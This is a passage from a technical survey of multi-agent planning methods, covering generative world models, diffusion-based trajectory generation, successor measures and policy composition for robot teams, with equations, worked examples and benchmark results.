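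*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026), also for single agents, trains one network on demonstrations without recorded actions to predict the next few subgoals as embeddings. It then uses a separate action-conditioned world model, trained on actions but not on the task, to search for actions that lead to the first subgoal. If the first network predicts several sequences of subgoals, FF-JEPA follows the one whose first subgoal the search got closest to.

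In a simulated building where a four-legged robot had to find named objects, FF-JEPA succeeded in 91 per cent of trials with sampled subgoals. The same world model succeeded in 5 per cent when it searched directly towards an image of the final goal. The comparison somewhat favours FF-JEPA, because it had demonstrations that the direct search lacked. A version that always predicted the average next subgoal succeeded in 82 per cent, and it failed mostly when the robot was stuck against a wall and the prediction stayed the same. On two manipulation tasks, the average subgoal worked better than sampled ones. All results come from two training runs.

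In the building, FF-JEPA did as well with one sampled subgoal as with a choice among four or eight, whereas MAGI gained nothing with one sample. The difference is probably due to the behaviour each model predicts. FF-JEPA's subgoals come from expert demonstrations, so almost any sample is useful. MAGI's model predicts what the team's own half-trained policies would do, so its goals are better than that only when the critic chooses among several samples.

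A team of robots could also split planning into stages as FF-JEPA does, but the second stage would have to plan in the joint action space again whenever the robots interact on the way to their places in the goal state.

### Predicting the same future from different views

In *One Future, Every Robot*, Gazzaev, Gavrilov and Muravyov (2026) study whether a team of robots can share a predicted future without a central computer. In their method, CS-JEPA, each robot predicts the state of the whole swarm two and four steps ahead, using its last 16 observations and messages from its neighbours. A message is 64 numbers, or 256 bytes, per step. The basic version receives no future actions, so its predictions are state-only.

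The target is an embedding of the future swarm, made up of one overall summary and a four-by-four grid of local summaries. It has 1,105 numbers whether the swarm has ten robots or a hundred. During training, a program with access to the full state computes the target, and every robot learns to predict it. The loss does not reward the robots for agreeing with each other.

Gazzaev and colleagues compared CS-JEPA with an otherwise matched network that learned to reconstruct the robots' future positions, velocities and tasks. In all twelve training runs, the robots' predictions of quantities such as how connected the swarm would be differed less from one another with CS-JEPA. The predictions were also more accurate, so the robots had not all settled on the same uninformative answer. Prediction error was 28 per cent lower under the training conditions and 64 to 76 per cent lower with new communication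 networks or larger swarms. Training used swarms of 10 and 18 robots, and the largest test swarm had 108. Networks trained directly on the measured quantities produced predictions that agreed even more closely but were less accurate.

CS-JEPA predicts one future and has no critic to choose among several, so its shared prediction does not yet give the robots a shared goal. For planning, Gazzaev and colleagues trained a version that also takes a candidate plan as input. Each robot scores 25 plans for itself, carries out the best one for four steps and then plans again. A team of 16 therefore makes 400 evaluations each time it plans, instead of scoring all of the about 2 × 10²² combinations of the robots' plans.

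In simulated flights of 8 and 16 small drones, this improved a combined score for task performance, connectivity and safety by 5 per cent over the reconstruction network, with gains in 12 of 16 training runs. It beat a fixed flocking rule in all 16 runs. In a separate test on recorded alternatives, CS-JEPA estimated the plans' values with 45 per cent less error than the reconstruction network did, but the plans it selected were no closer to the best available.

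## Generating whole state trajectories and recovering the actions

MAGI predicts a single future state and relies on the agents' policies to reach it. A model can instead generate every step in a segment of the team's future at once. The first step shows where each agent should be next, so the planner only has to infer which action takes it there. Like MAGI's direct predictions, generating the segment at once avoids the build-up of errors in a step-by-step rollout.

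### A hidden vector for each agent's segment

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Generative Models* (Krupnik, Mordatch and Tamar, 2019) generates segments for two agents with a variational autoencoder similar to MAGI's. The decoder takes the previous segment and two hidden vectors, $z^1$ and $z^2$, and returns the next $H$ states and actions of both agents. Each vector stands for one agent's behaviour over the segment, such as going round an obstacle on the left.

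In a cooperative task, the planner searches for the best pair of vectors:

$$\max_{z^1,\,z^2}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(x_t, y_t)\right]$$

where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two agents' decoded states. The planner draws several starting values, improves them by following the gradient of the predicted reward through the decoder, and keeps the best result. To look further ahead, it decodes several segments in a row. The agents then carry out the first segment and plan again.

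Each vector should control only its own agent. A simpler model generates agent 1's segment first and then agent 2's segment given agent 1's, but it fails when agent 2 can block agent 1. For example, agent 2 could be standing in the entrance to a narrow tunnel that agent 1 has to enter. Agent 1's segment does not depend on agent 2's vector, $z^2$, so the planner never finds a future in which agent 2 blocks the tunnel. Krupnik and colleagues therefore add a training term that makes each vector as informative as possible about its own agent's actions.

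### How far this shrinks the search

The main experiment has two robot arms pushing an object off a platform. Each arm has two motors and a segment lasts 20 steps, so a direct search would have to choose 80 motor values per segment. Searching the 16-dimensional latent space instead means choosing 16 numbers, or 32 if each arm has its own latent vector. The planner looks 20 segments, or 400 steps, ahead. This takes 20 calls to the decoder, compared with 400 calls to a one-step model.

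The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of agents. A robot with five discrete actions has 5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³ possible action sequences over 20 steps. If the planner draws only ten candidate segments for each robot, there are 100 combinations for two robots and 10¹⁰ for ten. The planner can avoid listing the combinations by following a gradient, but it may stop at a local optimum.

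On the arms task, with 650,000 steps of data, the planner's average reward was −0.72 ± 0.44, compared with −1.79 ± 0.76 for MADDPG, the model-free method that had collected the data. With 3.3 million steps, the scores were −0.68 ± 0.42 and −0.79 ± 0.12, too close to separate the methods. With the smaller dataset, choosing the best of 20 random starting values did as well as improving them by gradient (−0.71), while gradient search from a single starting value did much worse and varied widely (−2.25 ± 3.29). These results suggest that variety among the candidates mattered more than refining them. That is a concern for larger teams, because a fixed number of samples covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the team grows.

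In a separate pursuit task, a predator using segments stayed closer to its prey than one using a one-step model. When a wall separated predator and prey at the start, the average distance was 0.95 with segments and 1.25 with the one-step model. The one-step planner exploited errors in its model and planned routes through the wall.

### Denoising the team's future

*MADiff* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search over hidden vectors with a diffusion model that denoises the team's next several observations together, producing a plausible sequence for every agent. DIMA also uses denoising, but only to predict the next state from a given joint action. MADiff leaves actions out of its sequences because they change less smoothly than states and are harder to model.

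One network with shared weights processes each agent's sequence. Attention at several layers lets the sequences exchange information, so robot 1's path can bend away from robot 2's while the network is still generating both. Zhu and colleagues preferred this to joining all the observations into one long input, which would fix the agents' order and make the network learn about each agent separately.

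MADiff learns from a fixed dataset of recorded play, in which each trajectory comes with the total reward it earned. This is called *offline* learning, because the agents collect no new experience. To generate good behaviour, the network estimates the noise twice, once with a high target return $y$ as input and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\tau, \varnothing) + \omega\left[\epsilon(\tau, y) - \epsilon(\tau, \varnothing)\right]$$

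Here $\tau$ is the noisy trajectory and $\omega$ was 1.2 in the experiments. If the estimate for a coordinate is 0.5 without the target and 0.7 with it, the model uses 0.74. This guidance favours trajectories that resemble successful ones, whether those succeeded through good decisions or luck.

### One control step

Suppose the three robots stand at 3, 4 and 8 on a line, with landmarks at 0, 5 and 10, and a central controller runs MADiff with a horizon of 24.

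1. The controller creates a sequence of 24 positions for each robot. It fills the first place with the robot's current position and the other 23 with noise.
2. The network estimates the noise in all three sequences, with and without the target return, and removes part of it. The controller puts the true current positions back in the first places and repeats this until no noise is left.
3. The finished sequences might begin 3, 2, 1 for robot 1, 4, 5, 5 for robot 2 and 8, 9, 10 for robot 3.
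4. An *inverse dynamics model* takes the first two entries of each sequence and returns the action that leads from one to the other, $\hat{a}^i_t = I(o^i_t, \hat{o}^i_{t+1})$. Robot 1 moves left, and robots 2 and 3 move right.
5. The robots act, the controller discards the rest of the plan, and the process starts again from the new positions.

The controller makes three inverse dynamics calls instead of comparing joint actions, of which there are 27 if each robot can move left, move right or stay.

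Denoising takes up most of the planning time. With 15 denoising steps on one RTX 3090 graphics card, MADiff took 124 milliseconds to generate trajectories for 8 agents and 127 milliseconds for 64 agents, because the card processes the agents in parallel. That allows about eight decisions a second. SeqWM made decisions about ten times faster, although the tasks and settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

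### Sensible plans that collide

Suppose two robots regularly meet head-on in a corridor. In half of the recordings both keep to their own left, and in the rest both keep to their own right, so they never collide. A separate generator for each robot would correctly learn that its robot goes left half the time. But if the generators sample independently, one robot will keep left while the other keeps right in half of all meetings. They will then be on the same side of the corridor and collide, even though each path on its own matches recorded behaviour.

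If $n$ robots must all follow the same convention out of two, independently sampled paths agree with probability $2 \times 0.5^n$, which is 50 per cent for two robots and 0.2 per cent for ten. A joint generator avoids this problem because it draws all the paths in one sample.

If every robot runs its own copy of a joint generator, their plans may conflict. MADiff can work this way, with each agent filling in only its own observation, generating a future for the whole team, and carrying out its own part. Robot 1's sample may show everybody keeping left while robot 2's shows everybody keeping right. Using the same random noise would give both robots the same plan only if they also had the same observations.

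In one episode with three landmarks, two of MADiff's agents both planned to take the middle landmark, each predicting that the other would take the upper one. Once one of them was close to the middle, the other changed its plan. Across 100 episodes, the agents' plans agreed increasingly often over the first nine steps. Replanning can therefore resolve a mismatch if the agents have time before they collide.

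### What MADiff gained from joint sampling

The three particle tasks, each with a team of three agents, compare central control with separate copies. In Spread, the agents cover landmarks, and in Tag and World, they chase a faster opponent. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches the expert that produced the best dataset. "Medium" data come from a partly trained team. OMAR, an offline learning method without a generator, was the best baseline in every row.

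| Task and dataset | MADiff, central | MADiff, separate copies | OMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, expert | 116.7 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 5.3 | 114.9 ± 2.6 |
| Spread, medium | 58.2 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 7.7 | 47.9 ± 18.9 |
| Spread, random | 4.3 ± 2.6 | 6.9 ± 3.1 | 34.4 ± 5.3 |
| Tag, expert | 167.6 ± 18.6 | 120.9 ± 14.6 | 116.2 ± 19.8 |
| Tag, medium | 132.9 ± 15.0 | 77.2 ± 10.4 | 66.7 ± 23.2 |
| World, medium | 158.2 ± 6.3 | 123.5 ± 4.5 | 74.6 ± 11.5 |

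Central control was far better at chasing, where the predators have to close in together. Some of that gap exists because the central controller also has every agent's observations. Both forms of MADiff did badly on random data, because MADiff can only imitate the better trajectories in a dataset and random play contains few of them.

Predicting teammates helped even when each agent acted alone. On medium Spread data, the full version scored 53.2, and a version that did not learn to predict the other agents scored 35.4. The largest team tested was eight Marines on SMAC. Giving each agent its own copy of the model is unsuited to tens or hundreds of agents, because each agent has to predict all the others.

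### When two states do not determine the action

Inverse dynamics works well if only one action leads from the current state to the predicted one. In *DPDP*, a single-agent method, An and Zhou (2026) point out that several actions can lead to similar next states, for instance when a body has more motors than it needs. An inverse dynamics model that minimizes squared error then tends to predict the average of those actions, which may be a bad action.

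Suppose a robot has to get past a pillar to reach a planned state directly behind it. In the data, robots steered 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. Always predicting 30 degrees right gives an average squared error of 1,800, because the prediction is 60 degrees off in half the cases. Predicting straight ahead is always 30 degrees off, which gives an error of 900, so training to minimise squared error favours steering the robot into the pillar.

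The remedy is to predict a distribution over actions and sample from it, so that the robot goes left or right but never straight ahead. An and Zhou do this with a second diffusion model, which generates an action $a$ given the current state $s$ and the planned state $g$. By Bayes' rule, this distribution is

$$p_I(a \mid s, g) \propto P(g \mid s, a)\,p_B(a \mid s)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the action leads to the planned state and $p_B$ is how often the action occurs in the data. The second factor means that a common action can win over a better one. DPDP keeps the first factor but replaces $p_B$ with a policy $p_Q$ trained to favour valuable actions. Because $P$ is unknown, the method makes this change by multiplying $p_I$ by the ratio of $p_Q$ to $p_B$.

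Suppose robots in the data went left 80 per cent of the time, but $p_Q$ gives going right a probability of 0.9. If both routes reach the planned state equally reliably, the robot now goes right 90 per cent of the time. On standard single-agent benchmarks, DPDP achieved a higher average return than the planner it was built on, both in locomotion and in two sets of maze tasks. In the mazes, it also beat the value-trained policy acting alone.

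Recovering each agent's action separately from the planned states is not enough for a team. Suppose two robots are fastened to a crate that moves one metre for each robot that runs its motor, and the plan is to move it one metre. Either robot could move the crate, and the planned states do not specify which. If each robot samples from its own correct distribution, it runs its motor with probability one half, so both motors run a quarter of the time and neither does a quarter of the time. The plan then succeeds only half the time, even though the predicted trajectory was consistent. The robots would have to sample their actions jointly or in turn, as they do when choosing actions directly.

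### New training data, one agent at a time

A generator can also produce extra training data for another learning algorithm, so that the team does not have to wait for denoising when it acts. *MASTARS* does this by regenerating recorded trajectories from each agent's highest-value moment onwards. It uses MADiff's architecture but generates trajectories one agent at a time, because generating them independently often led to collisions and generating them jointly mostly reproduced the original data. In one jointly generated sample, two agents headed for the same landmark, as agents did in the mediocre recordings.

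Generating trajectories one agent after another can also make later agents' observations slightly inconsistent with earlier ones. In a simple version, landmarks that should have stayed still moved. MASTARS addresses this with a method like image inpainting. At every denoising stage, it reinserts the finished trajectories with a matching amount of noise, and the network fills in the rest around them. MASTARS also discards any trajectory whose steps disagree too much with a learned transition model.

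In the particle tasks, 8.4 per cent of the steps in MASTARS's data contained a collision, compared with 13.3 per cent in data generated jointly by MADiff. The error in landmark positions was less than half of MADiff's. The data also led to better policies. With OMAR as the learning algorithm, MASTARS's data raised the average score over nine particle datasets from 29.4 to 40.8, while MADiff's raised it to 32.9. On SMAC maps with three, five and eight agents, OMAR's average win rate rose from 60 to 86 per cent. On SMACv2, the average rose from 19 to 48 per cent, and no competing source of data gave an average above 25 per cent.

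The order of the agents seems to matter too. MASTARS starts with the agent whose best moment comes latest, so that agents with more left to regenerate can adapt to the others. This order scored 41.1 on average in the particle tasks, against 32.9 for a random order and 35.2 for the reverse. The random order oddly did worse than the reverse, so some of the difference may be noise.

### Trajectories that follow the current policies

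More data of the same kind does not help agents adapt to one another, because the data still contain their teammates' old actions. *CODA* (Hedman, Tessera and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose a number between −1 and 1 and receive the product as their reward. Agent 1 should raise its number if agent 2's is positive and lower it if agent 2's is negative. Suppose that in the data agent 2's numbers average 0.1 and agent 1's average −0.1. An algorithm that takes teammates' actions from the data pushes agent 1 up to 1 and agent 2 down to −1, which gives the worst possible reward. This happens even if the dataset contains every combination of numbers.

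CODA generates new data as the policies change. Its diffusion model produces whole trajectories of states, observations, actions and rewards for the team, and each denoising step follows the direction

$$\nabla_{\tau} \log p(\tau) + \lambda \sum_{t} \nabla_{\mathbf{a}_t} \log \pi(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{o}_t)$$

The first term keeps the trajectory similar to the recorded ones. The second moves its actions towards those the current policies $\pi$ would take, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. In the product game, agent 2 then learns from data in which agent 1 already plays a positive number, and the two agents converge on the best reward. MADDPG does not converge on it when trained on the original data or on ordinary generated data.

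The gains were smaller in multi-agent MuJoCo, where Hedman and colleagues tested a HalfCheetah with two agents and an Ant with four, using 16 training runs each. CODA helped most on HalfCheetah datasets that contained expert behaviour, but on the best dataset the average returns with and without generated data all lay between 7,186 and 7,208. With medium and poor data, CODA did no better than generation without the policy term. This is probably because the policies move beyond the behaviour in such datasets as they improve, and the first term keeps the generated trajectories from following them.

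MADiff, MASTARS and CODA all depend on recorded behaviour. *Diffusing to Coordinate* (2026) notes that methods restricted to fixed datasets avoid the problem of exploring together, which a team must solve when it learns by acting. If the recordings never show three robots lifting a crate together, a generator trained on them is unlikely to produce that behaviour.

### Generating views and actions together

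A model that generates actions along with states doesn't need inverse dynamics. CODA uses this approach to create training data, and MAWAM uses it to control robots. In *MAWAM*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with a model pretrained on single robots and train it on demonstrations by teams. Each sample contains 24 steps of actions for every robot and eight future images from each robot's own cameras, spaced three steps apart. Attention connects all the robots' actions and images during denoising, so the model can generate both sides of a handover jointly. The robots carry out the first eight steps together, and then the model generates a new sample. In simulation, those eight steps cover 0.4 seconds of movement.

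Two real two-armed robots collected laundry in a bag, folded a towel and handed over an umbrella, with 30 trials of each task.

| Method | Laundry | Towel | Umbrella | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWAM | 53.3% | 63.3% | 86.7% | 67.8% |
| MAWAM without attention between robots | 36.7% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 52.2% |
| MA-VLA, which generates actions without images | 30.0% | 46.7% | 70.0% | 48.9% |

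The standard error of each average is about five percentage points, so the 16-point gain from attention between robots is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The gain is the most direct evidence from hardware that robots do better when they generate their state trajectories together.

In simulation, MAWAM succeeded in 90.3 per cent of trials on eight tasks with two to four arms. Removing the attention between arms lowered success from 95 to 39 per cent on a task where four arms pass a shoe down a line. Removing image prediction from the team training lowered success at placing food from 78 to 47 per cent. Future images are therefore useful as a training target, even though the robots sample only one future and act on it, without searching over alternatives.

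## Predicting the discounted distribution of future states

To predict how much reward a policy will earn, a planner needs only the amount of time the team will spend in each state, with later visits counting for less. The *successor measure* is a probability distribution that contains this information. A generated trajectory gives the team's state at every step, but the planner doesn't need the order of the states for this prediction.

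### A value without a rollout

Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The successor measure of a later state $x$ is

$$m(x \mid s, a) = (1-\gamma)\left[p_1(x) + \gamma\,p_2(x) + \gamma^2\,p_3(x) + \dots\right]$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the probability that the agent is in $x$ after $j$ steps. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, explain the measure by imagining that the agent stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. Then $m(x \mid s,a)$ is the probability that it stops in $x$. With γ = 0.9, it stops after ten steps on average.

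If the reward depends only on the state that the agent reaches, the value of the action is the average reward under this distribution, multiplied by the average number of steps:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim m(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[r(x)\right]$$

Take a robot that is either off its landmark or on it. Each attempt to move there succeeds with probability one half, and once there the robot stays. It earns 1 for every step that ends on the landmark, and γ is 0.9. If $u$ is the successor measure of being on the landmark after a move from off it, then

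$$u = 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5u)$$

which gives $u$ ≈ 0.909 and a value of 9.09. If the robot waits for one step before moving, the measure falls to 0.9 × 0.909 ≈ 0.818 and the value to 8.18, so it should move at once. If a designer later adds a penalty of 2 for every step off the landmark, the same distribution gives the new value of moving: 10 × (0.909 − 2 × 0.091) ≈ 7.27.

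The measure discards the order of events, so it can't score a task that requires the robot to visit one landmark before another, unless the state records the earlier visit. For a team, $x$ must also be the joint state of all the agents. If two robots each spend half their time at the same crate, they might be there together half the time or never, and separate measures for each robot would not distinguish these cases.

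### Geometric and universal horizon models

A *geometric horizon model* is a generative network that draws samples from the successor measure. It learns by *bootstrapping*, which means that its own predictions serve as training targets. This is possible because the measure satisfies

$$m(x \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[s' = x] + \gamma\,m(x \mid s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that the policy chooses there, and $\mathbf{1}[s' = x]$ is 1 if $s'$ is $x$ and 0 otherwise. For a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, the training target is $s'$ itself with probability $1-\gamma$. Otherwise, the policy chooses an action in $s'$, and the target is a state that the model samples from there. The recordings need not come from the same policy, because the policy only has to supply $a'$.

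One call to the model replaces a whole rollout, so no error builds up from feeding states back in at planning time. Errors instead enter during training, through the targets. If the model matches its targets to within $\varepsilon$, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set of states, its total error $e$ satisfies $e \le \varepsilon + \gamma e$, so $e$ is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is $10\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $100\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. It grows in proportion to the average horizon, as does the bound for rollouts in an environment that does not amplify errors.

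Farebrother and colleagues attribute earlier models' systematic bias at long horizons to bootstrapping. They reduce this bias with flow matching, a generative method that gradually turns random noise into a sample. Flow matching also lets them control during training how errors in the targets spread.

Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, address a different weakness of geometric models, which have to learn rare, distant states and whose samples do not indicate how far ahead they are. With γ = 0.99, about 5 per cent of the sampled states lie more than 300 steps ahead. The paper's *universal horizon model* takes the number of steps $n$ as an additional input. Its target for one step is the recorded next state, and its target for $n+1$ steps is its own $n$-step prediction from that next state. Training can therefore cap $n$ and ignore the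 most distant futures.

Chung and colleagues compared four ways of looking ahead while training a value function from recorded data. The tasks come from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated navigation and manipulation for single agents. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

| Tasks | One-step model, rolled out | Recorded trajectories | Geometric model | Universal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
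| 50 standard | 45 | 52 | 48 | 55 |
| 25 with poor data | 32 | 23 | 38 | 39 |
| 25 long-horizon | 5 | 13 | 16 | 22 |

Direct prediction beat rollouts by a small margin on the standard tasks and a large one on the long tasks, as expected if compounding errors are the main problem with rollouts. But a model still has to learn the dynamics. In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, recorded trajectories led to success 46 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the universal model and 4 per cent for the geometric one.

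### Which actions the prediction depends on

For a team, a successor measure can take the joint action as input, one agent's action, or no action at all. With ten agents and five actions each, these choices lead to very different amounts of work:

| Input | Evaluations per state | What a planner can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Joint action | 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 | Any two joint actions |
| One agent's own action | 10 × 5 = 50 | One agent's actions while the others behave as usual |
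| No action | 1 | Situations, but not actions |

With the joint action as input, the planner must maximize $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ over $d^n$ joint actions. The exponent no longer includes the horizon, but only because the planner chooses one joint action and assumes the team will follow its policy afterwards. Bertsekas's multiagent rollout makes the same assumption, so samples from a successor measure could replace its simulations.

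A prediction for agent $i$ alone averages over the other agents' actions, $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$:

$$m_i(x \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)\, m(x \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

In the earlier payoff table, the payoff is 5 for (A, A), 10 for (B, B) and 0 for a mismatch. If agent 2 currently chooses A nine times out of ten, agent 1 estimates a payoff of 4.5 for A and 1 for B. Agent 1 would prefer B only if agent 2 chose B more than a third of the time.

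If the measure takes no action as input, it averages over everything the team might do, as MAGI's state-only prediction does for a fixed number of steps. A planner can use it to estimate how promising a situation is or to suggest goals, but not to rank actions.

### Reaching a team goal from local observations

Independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL), the method of Nimonkar and colleagues, estimates how likely the team is to reach a collective goal later, given one agent's observation and action. It does this without generating any future states.

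One network, $\phi$, turns an agent's observation and action into a vector, and another, $\psi$, does the same for a goal. The critic is the negative distance between the two vectors, $f(o,a,g) = -\lVert\phi(o,a) - \psi(g)\rVert$. Each training example combines one agent's observation and action with the outcome that the whole team reached some steps later. The number of steps is random and follows a geometric distribution with γ = 0.99, so it averages 100. For a batch of $K$ examples, training minimizes

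$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{e^{f(o_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(o_i,a_i,g_j)}} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{e^{f(o_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(o_j,a_j,g_i)}}$$

plus a small penalty on the size of the denominators. The first sum rewards the critic for picking out the outcome that followed an action, and the second for picking out the action that preceded an outcome. In a batch of two, if $f$ is −1 for the true pairs and −3 for the false ones, each fraction is 0.88.

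Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, prove for a closely related loss and a single agent why this classifier can serve as a value function. The best possible critic satisfies

$$e^{f(s,a,g)} = \frac{m(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

where $p(g)$ is how common the outcome is overall and $m$ describes the policies that collected the data. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 2 per cent overall, 6 per cent after retreating and 3 per cent after attacking. Then $e^f$ is 3 for retreating and 1.5 for attacking. Since $p(g)$ is the same for every action, dividing by it does not change which action is best.

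The critic can learn before the team has ever succeeded, because every outcome serves as a goal for the actions that led to it. In StarCraft, the commanded goal is to bring the enemies' total health to zero. If the team loses and the enemies have 60 points left, the critic still learns which actions lead to 60, but it has to generalize from such outcomes to zero. All agents share one policy network, which learns to choose actions with a high $f$. It takes an agent's own observation and the goal as inputs, so the agents can act without a central controller.

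The main tests used SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC, with 50 million steps of experience and five training runs. For every method, the reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The baselines were IPPO and MAPPO, two versions of PPO. In IPPO, each agent learns from its own observations. The table gives each method's highest win rate during training, in per cent.

| Map | Agents | ICRL | MAPPO | IPPO |
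|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 94 ± 6 | 36 ± 49 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 95 ± 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 5 | 95 ± 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 100 ± 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8m | 8 | 84 ± 7 | 0 | 0 |

Two methods designed for sparse rewards also failed on 2s3z, where MASER had a win rate of 1 per cent and LAGMA 0. Using the highest win rate from each run favours methods whose performance fluctuates. ICRL had an estimated 94 per cent chance of beating MAPPO on a randomly chosen map by this measure, and an 86 per cent chance by the win rate at the end of training. The baselines do much better on StarCraft with the usual rewards for damage and kills, so these results apply only to learning from wins.

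ICRL's advantage was smaller on SMACv2. ICRL learned faster than both baselines with five and ten agents, but MAPPO finished ahead with five. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the random starting conditions made the baselines explore more. In a particle game where predators chase a faster prey, ICRL scored 4,705 ± 850 with three agents, compared with 3,643 ± 82 for IPPO. With six agents, ICRL scored 16,294 ± 2,205 and IPPO scored 5,159 ± 1,760.

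They also divided simulated robots among several agents and counted how many of 1,000 steps the robot spent within half a metre of a target position. A single-agent version of the same method, with one policy for all the joints, provides a useful comparison:

| Robot | ICRL | One policy for all joints | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 271 ± 30 | 235 ± 35 | 7 ± 9 |
| Half-Cheetah | 902 ± 12 | 903 ± 22 | 0 |
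| Humanoid | 3.4 ± 0.9 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0 |

Averaging over the other limbs' actions therefore cost nothing measurable on these robots, although neither version really learned to control the humanoid.

Using total enemy health as the goal gives ICRL information about what matters in a battle, while the baselines only receive wins and losses. This does not seem to explain ICRL's performance on 2s3z, because it did even better there when Nimonkar and colleagues replaced the goal with a full set of observations in which the enemies happened to be dead. Reusing failed attempts was not enough by itself either. After eight million steps in one comparison, ICRL scored 0.82, while the best of four other methods that also relabel outcomes as goals scored 0.38. ICRL does depend on its critic receiving the policy's action probabilities as input. When the critic received the chosen actions instead, the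 team never won on 2s3z.

### Successor distances for individual agents

A successor measure can also tell a team which states are hard to reach and therefore worth exploring. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, use the *successor distance*

$$d(x,y) = \log\frac{p_\gamma(y \mid y)}{p_\gamma(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_\gamma(y \mid x)$ is the discounted probability of being in $y$ after starting in $x$, with the starting state included. In the landmark example, the distance from off to on is log(1/0.818) ≈ 0.20. The distance from on to off is infinite, because the robot never leaves. Each agent receives a bonus equal to its distance from the closest state that it visited earlier in the episode.

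The EFXplorer method learns a separate distance for each agent because the joint state has too many possible values. One robot on a grid of 25 cells has 625 ordered pairs of states. Ten robots have 25¹⁰ joint states and about 9 × 10²⁷ ordered pairs, and recorded play covers almost none of those pairs.

In an ablation with five training runs per variant, distances between individual states led to higher team rewards than distances between joint states, and also worked better than distances between the agents' observations. Son and colleagues attribute the weaker results with observations to the fact that an agent's observations include its teammates, so the distances change whenever the teammates' behaviour does.

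A distance computed separately for each agent cannot reward new combinations of their states. If two robots have each visited both sides of a crate but never stood on opposite sides at the same time, they earn no bonus when they first do. Agents that explore separately can also disrupt the team. EFXplorer therefore bases each policy update on the smaller of two quantities: the estimated gain in team reward and the amount by which the agent's expected bonus exceeds an adjustable budget, so a larger bonus can't make up for a loss to the team.

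### Successor features and policy libraries

A designer may know which quantities will matter without knowing their weights. Suppose the reward is $\phi(s,a)^\top w$, where $\phi$ lists features such as parcels delivered and energy used, and $w$ contains their weights. The *successor features* of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \phi(s_k,a_k) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a,\, \pi\right]$$

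The policy's value for any weights $w$ is then $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w$. If a robot's expected totals are 8 parcels and 5 units of energy, and parcels have weight 1, the value is 3 when energy has weight $-1$ and 5.5 when it has weight $-0.5$.

*Generalized policy improvement* uses this to build a policy for new weights from a library of $K$ old ones. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any policy in the library:

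$$\arg\max_a \max_k\, \psi^k(s,a)^\top w$$

For a single agent with accurate successor features, the resulting policy is never worse than the best policy in the library. The agent can always follow that best policy, and it chooses a different action only if that action's value is at least as high.

### Why separate choices can fail

Zhao and Li (2026) prove in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* that the guarantee fails when each agent in a team applies this rule to its own successor features. An agent's successor features describe what happens when its teammates follow a particular policy from the library, but the teammates are now choosing from the library too.

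Their counterexample has two agents that each act twice. If their first actions match, they move to state 0, and otherwise to state 1. An agent's reward depends only on its own action and the current state:

| | Agent 1: action 0 | Agent 1: action 1 | Agent 2: action 0 | Agent 2: action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| State 0 | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| State 1 | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

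Under the best policy in the library, agent 1 starts with action 0 and agent 2 with action 1. They move to state 1, where both take action 0, for a total of 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287.

When each agent chooses separately, agent 1 expects agent 2 to start with action 1, so it values action 0 at 33 + 101 = 134 and action 1 at 84. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to start with action 0, so it values action 0 at 56 + 119 = 175 and action 1 at 153. Both start with action 0 and end up in state 0, where the best they can do is 60 and 119, respectively. The total is 268. Agent 1 receives 93 instead of the 134 it expected, because agent 2 did not start with action 1. A central planner that applied the rule to joint actions would have both agents start with action 1, for the optimal total of 321.

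In the example, separate choices do worse than the library's best policy but better than its other policy, which earns 213. This doesn't support Zhao and Li's description of such results as worse than every policy in the library.

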